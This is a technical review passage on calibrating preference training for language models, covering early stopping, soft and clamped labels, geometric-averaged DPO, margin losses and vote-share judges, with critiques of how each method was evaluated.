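*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical case for early stopping. Bradley-Terry training is based on logistic regression. The paper studies the case where each example has one hard label, drawn at random from a true probability, and the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples. The model can then fit every label perfectly, even though the labels are partly chance.

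Wu and colleagues prove that stopping training at the right time recovers the true probabilities as the dataset grows. If training continues to convergence, a calibration error remains and loss on new data grows without limit. They also find a class of problems in which early stopping needs polynomially many examples to classify well, while any method that fits every label needs exponentially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, loss and classification error were low at a suitable stopping point and rose as the model began to fit every label.

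The result carries over to DPO only approximately. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that DPO reduces to logistic regression if the model's behaviour changes in proportion to small changes in its parameters. That approximation is reasonable early in training but must eventually fail as the gap grows without bound. Wu and colleagues also assume normally distributed features, and their ideal stopping time depends on the true parameters, which a developer doesn't know. A developer can use a validation set instead, provided they track loss, because accuracy may stay high long after the probabilities have become extreme.

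Early stopping works in their setting because examples share features. Patterns that are consistent across many examples change the model a lot early in training, and the model fits the quirks of individual labels later. This doesn't help with an isolated pair. In Xu and colleagues' equation, every isolated pair with a hard label reaches the same gap at the same time, whether 80% or 99.9% of people agree, so no single stopping time suits both levels of agreement.

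A smaller learning rate has the same limitation, because in that equation halving the rate is equivalent to training for half as long. Raising β, by contrast, keeps the policy closer to its starting point but makes its implied estimate of agreement worse. Suppose a run at β = 0.1 brings an isolated pair to an implied probability of 0.99, which changes the policy's log-odds by 46. The same run at β = 1 would change them by only about 9, but the implied probability would be 0.9999.

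Different pairs also need different settings. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) cites an earlier finding that easy pairs, with large true gaps, do best with a high β and subtle pairs with a low one. Fisch and colleagues similarly say that stopping training early enough to protect pairs of similar responses, where the chosen one loses probability fastest, leaves dissimilar pairs underfitted. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, call early stopping and lower learning rates ad hoc. They also report that in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs the two responses have equal scores, which makes any gap between them hard to justify.

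Stopping early can even leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF pursue equivalent objectives only if the reference policy doesn't favour the rejected response too strongly. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, 80% of people prefer A, but the reference policy makes B a billion times more probable. If a developer stops at an implied probability of 0.8, it matches the share of people who prefer A, but the policy still makes B about a thousand times more probable. Continuing to about 0.89 would make A and B equally probable, but would overstate how many people prefer A.

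These safeguards make an infinite gap unlikely in an ordinary run, but a developer still has to decide when the finite gaps are large enough, and the reward gap is a poor guide. Across the 16 tool-calling runs, checking whether the chosen responses had become more probable than under the reference policy was more informative than either the gap or accuracy for deciding which checkpoint to keep.

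## Whether softer targets train better models

Stopping early leaves the label unchanged. A developer can instead train on a richer label, such as the share of annotators who chose A or how strongly they preferred it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators persistently disagree, their vote shares estimate the true probabilities far better than any single vote, so training on the shares should improve calibration and reduce overfitting. The results for language models are more mixed, because some of the targets that worked best were deliberately inaccurate estimates of $p$, with errors in both directions.

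### Labels squeezed towards one half

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. The researchers gave the model a conversation, two responses, A and B, and a written principle for choosing between them. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as soft labels, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

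Anthropic had the model reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually committed to one option, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% improved them further. Without a limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses. Anthropic used the 40–60% range for its main results.

If nearly every label starts near 0 or 1, this clamp turns nearly every label into 0.4 or 0.6. It discards the model's information about which pairs were close, much like the constant label of 0.7 that produced most of VPO's gain with LLaMA. Suppose the model picks A in 90% of a group of similar pairs. Training on the unclamped labels leads to a gap of 2.20, while training on the clamped ones leads to a probability of 0.58, or a gap of 0.32. If the model picks A in 60% of the pairs, the gaps are 0.41 and 0.08.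 The clamp therefore shrinks these gaps by a factor of five to seven, which in RLHF resembles raising β by that factor.

The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons of harmlessness. The clamp applied only to the AI labels, so it also reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. That alone might explain why the responses became less extreme. Anthropic chose the range because the results looked better, and describes the improvement only qualitatively.

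### Fitting preferences better and writing worse

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the best results came from graded labels that the loss does not try to match. The method replaces the chosen response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(A)^{p}\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$, and the rejected response's with the mirror image. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves the usual DPO gap $g$ multiplied by $2p-1$, so the loss is

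$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,g\big)$$

The push on the gap is $(2p-1)\,\sigma(-(2p-1)g)$. An evenly split pair has no effect on the model, and a pair with a label of 1 has the same effect as in ordinary DPO. The table shows the push when $p$ is 0.8, which conservative DPO uses as an ordinary soft label.

| Current gap | DPO, hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
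| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

At a gap of zero, the two soft methods push equally hard. Conservative DPO then stops at 1.39, where the model's probability matches the label, but geometric DPO never stops. Its optimal gap is infinite for any $p$ above one half. The label sets how much the model learns from a pair, and no longer sets how large the gap should be. The IPO version works similarly. It keeps IPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$ for every pair and weights the squared error by $(2p-1)^2$. (Substituting the averages into IPO's loss literally would instead raise the target for divided pairs, to $1/(2\beta(2p-1))$.)

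The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on soft labels from a larger model, PaLM 2-L. The labels were the probabilities PaLM 2-L gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when choosing the better response, averaged over both orders of the pair. On the usual preference datasets, most labels were between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built closer pairs by matching winning responses with PaLM 2-L's own. They also added a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, such as seeing a film, and a version of it that excluded pairs with labels of 0.8 or above. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against PaLM 2-L, with PaLM 2-L also acting as the judge.

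| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plans | Plans, no high labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO, hard labels | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| IPO, hard labels | 20.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
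| IPO, soft targets | 19.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Geometric IPO | 21.9 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58.7 | 54.1 |

Geometric averaging beats hard-label DPO by two or three points. The gap between hard-label DPO and conservative DPO is larger. In the last column, no label indicates much more than 80% agreement, yet hard-label DPO, which treats every label as certain, beats conservative DPO, which fits the labels accurately, by 16 points.

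Conservative DPO wrote the worst plans of the three methods, but it was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the AI rater would choose. All the methods did well when one plan came from a person and the other from PaLM 2-L, as in training. When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had written one of the plans, DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% and 66.3%, respectively.

The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, and illustrate it with a problem that has 100 possible actions. The training data has two peaks, one in a region of low reward. With conservative DPO, the learned rewards fit the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favours actions in the low-reward peak because they are common in the training data. DPO and geometric DPO move the policy towards high-reward actions.

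A simpler possible explanation is that conservative DPO lost because its policy stayed too close to the reference, which a lower β could correct. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but the reference policy makes B nine times as likely. At β = 1, an accurate gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of A by 4, so a model that always writes its most likely response still writes B. Doubling the gap multiplies the odds by 16, and the model writes A. Halving β while keeping the accurate gap has the same effect. The researchers' plot comparing β values includes DPO, which did best at 0.1, and geometric DPO, which did best at 0.3, but not conservative DPO.

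The best estimate of $p$ may not be the best training target, at least in DPO, where the same number determines both the estimated preference and how far the model should move. Developers who train a separate reward model can fit $p$ as accurately as possible and then choose β based on results. Lowering β enlarges every gap between responses by the same factor, whereas hard labels exaggerate weak preferences most, so the two aren't equivalent.

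### Strength ratings as margins and weights

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests whether the strength of a preference improves a reward model. Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The three losses are

$$\text{regular: } -\log\sigma(g)\qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(g-m)\qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(g)$$

The margin loss, from Llama 2, keeps the gradient large until the gap exceeds $m$. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. Neither has a finite optimum for an uncontradicted pair, so both still treat the label as hard, and the strength of the preference affects only how fast the gap grows. The gaps below are for an isolated pair, solved as for DPO earlier, at the time when the regular loss reaches a probability of 0.8.

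| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Margin | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Scaled | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A developer who stops after one pass therefore gets larger gaps for stronger preferences, even when every label is unanimous. The scaled loss and the margin loss differ more when similar pairs have conflicting labels. If 80% of votes favour A and every vote is "slightly better", the scaled loss settles at the correct gap of 1.39 and the margin loss at 2.15.

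The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for one pass over 6,766 pairs, once from scratch and once starting from a model that predicts helpfulness ratings. The resulting models had these accuracies on RewardBench.

| Loss | From scratch | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 on its own, and further training with the regular loss lowered that slightly. It was trained to predict a score from 0 to 4 with a squared-error loss, so the optimal output for every response is finite. It also scored higher than all three Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch, though it learned from different judgements of the same responses.

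The scaled loss does better from both starting points, which makes its advantage more credible, but the advantage is small. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates and several checkpoints and reported the model with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same test to choose the model and to evaluate it. RewardBench also checks only whether the better response scores higher, so it can't show whether the sizes of the gaps between scores improved.

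The difference nearly disappeared when they used the same three losses for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the starting model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 85.0. They did not repeat that run with a reward model trained on the regular loss, so it's unclear whether a reward model that scores 1.2 points higher on RewardBench would produce a better chatbot.

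Another of their tests examined the filter that removes dissent. Starting from the model that scored 93.7, keeping the pairs with widely spread scores lowered accuracy to 92.7. Averaging all the annotators' scores, instead of the closest three, lowered it further, to 92.3. The researchers conclude that the filter removes noise. But a model trained only on clear cases could do well on RewardBench while learning little about pairs that people disagree on. Every version of the data also combined the votes before training, so the test doesn't compare hard labels with vote shares.

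### A separate scale for each prompt

A fixed margin treats "better" as meaning the same thing on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues add a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt and is meant to reflect how uncertain judgements on it are. With $g$ as DPO's reward gap, they try two losses:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{q}-m\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{g-m}{q}\right)$$

Suppose $m$ is 1 and $q$ is 2. The model's score for the pair becomes positive when the gap exceeds 2 under the first loss, but when it exceeds only 1 under the second. The larger scale in the second loss also makes that loss less sensitive on either side of a gap of 1.

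Most prompts have only one comparison, so the method estimates $q$ in stages. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. Each model then computes reward gaps for the group it wasn't trained on. A small network learns to predict, from the prompt alone, a scale between ½ and 2 that best fits those gaps to the annotators' strength ratings. The method then freezes the network and uses its scales to train the final model. The best version uses the second loss and also divides each response's log-ratio by its length.

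Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, and a Skywork reward model compared the results with ordinary DPO. The best version won 68.00% of comparisons on the 400 prompts used to select it and 65.31% on 800 others. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.62%, compared with 16.39% for DPO.

| Strength margin plus | Wins against DPO |
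|---|---|
| Nothing else | 54.75% |
| Learned scale | 55.81% |
| Length normalization | 56.56% |
| Both | 65.31% |

Each addition alone contributes about one or two points, but together they add more than ten. This interaction may be real, because response length distorts the fitted scale. However, every result comes from a single training run, and the reported intervals reflect only variation from the choice of prompts. The five preliminary models also required computation that DPO didn't.

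Even if the gain holds up, it doesn't show that $q$ measures disagreement. Choices depend only on the reward gap divided by the scale, so doubling both leaves the choices unchanged. Known margins can sometimes separate the gap from the scale. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a margin of 1. The first two reward gaps must add up to the third, but the margins don't, and the size of the mismatch determines $q$. Khorasani and colleagues prove that margins can separate the gap from the scale only on prompts with some inconsistency of this kind. They found it on 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts and on none of HelpSteer2's.

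For the other prompts, the network generalises from patterns in the preliminary models' errors, which may come from hard tasks, vague prompts or poor training. Khorasani and colleagues show that a prompt can get a larger scale just because its response lengths vary more, which is why they normalise for length. In another of their examples, two prompts have identical errors but their fitted scales still diverge. The training data came from NVIDIA's combined labels after the filter had removed nearly all visible dissent, so the network had almost no disagreement to learn from.

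The same ambiguity affects models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train such a model on annotators' vote shares. They fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.977 and 0.5, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But other reward models or AI judges supply the threshold labels, so part of the fitted variance may reflect how hard their scores are to predict.

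### More votes or more prompts

A developer who wants vote shares has to decide how to divide a fixed number of votes among prompts. Li and colleagues compared two ways to train an AI judge to estimate these shares. For 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, they trained the judge to write the observed share, and for 50,000 prompts with one vote each, they used reinforcement learning. The table gives the judge's mean squared error against ten fresh votes per prompt, and how often it agreed with the majority.

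| Method | Gemma 2 9B, error | Gemma, agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B, error | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.116 | 81% | 0.178 | 74% |
| No training, rescaled by one factor | 0.084 | 81% | 0.117 | 74% |
| 5,000 prompts, ten votes each | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 83% |
| 50,000 prompts, one vote each | 0.076 | 87% | 0.089 | 86% |

Both models did better with the larger set of prompts. Since the training algorithm also differed, Li and colleagues reran reinforcement learning with Qwen on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The result was still worse than on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, so the algorithm doesn't explain the whole advantage. The second row is a reason for caution, because for Gemma, dividing an untrained judge's log-odds by one well-chosen number gave a lower error than training on 50,000 votes grouped in tens.

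Sampling theory also favours more prompts over more votes per pair when a network pools similar pairs. Suppose $p$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across similar pairs. With 5,000 pairs and ten votes each, the variance of the estimated mean is (0.04 + 0.012)/5,000. The first term comes from differences between pairs and the second from the votes. With 50,000 pairs and one vote each, the variance is 0.16/50,000, less than a third as large. But single votes don't show how much $p$ varies between pairs, and collecting new prompts and responses may cost more than collecting extra votes.

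For each vote, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash played one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a "concision champion" who penalises unnecessary words. The everyday user persona had four times the weight of each of the others, so it cast about 40% of the votes. The target shares therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of personas and weights. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had labelled. Gemma agreed with the experts' majority 73.2% of the time after training on single votes and 68.6% after training on groups of ten, or 72.5% if it also learned to reason first. The test used only the experts' majority choice, so it doesn't show whether the predicted shares match how human votes split.

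Training on individual votes can work better than averaging them into a soft label. In experiments with image labels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on each image's votes in turn beat training on their average when each image had only a few votes. With many votes per image, the two methods worked equally well. They also show that drawing one vote at random on each pass has the same expected loss as using the soft label, so any difference must come from how training proceeds.

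Soft labels can also make a model worse on unanimous items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, and the models predicted disagreement on more comments than the annotators actually disagreed on. The models identified contested comments only slightly better than a simple method based on word frequencies, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher. A preference model that learned the same general uncertainty would be less confident than it should be on pairs with a clear answer.

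### What the judges reward

Most of these gains depend on a judge that may share the faults of hard labels.

| Experiment | Source of the training labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped labels | A language model | Qualitative impressions |
| Geometric averaging | PaLM 2-L | PaLM 2-L |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | People, after filtering out dissent | RewardBench's fixed answers |
| Prompt scales | People, after filtering out dissent | Skywork and GPT-4.1 |
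| Vote-share judges | Gemini playing personas | Gemini's votes and an expert majority |

None of these experiments used unfiltered human vote shares for training and also had people compare the trained models. The test of geometric averaging is the most circular, since a model trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences will score well when PaLM 2-L is the judge. Skywork is independent of HelpSteer3's annotators, but like most reward models it was trained on chosen-rejected pairs, and on MultiPref the gaps between its scores identified pairs that divide people no better than chance. A response's win under Skywork is therefore weak evidence of how many people would prefer it.

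Counting wins also exaggerates small improvements. In the experiments with geometric averaging, a response won if PaLM 2-L gave it a probability of at least 0.5, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 counted as a full win. The researchers also averaged the probabilities, and on that measure the average gain over the other methods against PaLM 2-L was roughly half as large or less on all six datasets. On helpfulness, for example, it fell from 2.9 points to 1.6.

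Win rates favour confident models for another reason. If 80% of people prefer A to B, a model that always writes A will win more comparisons than one that writes A 80% of the time, even if the human judges are perfectly accurate. A model trained on a target that preserves the minority's share can therefore have a lower win rate while doing what its designers intended.
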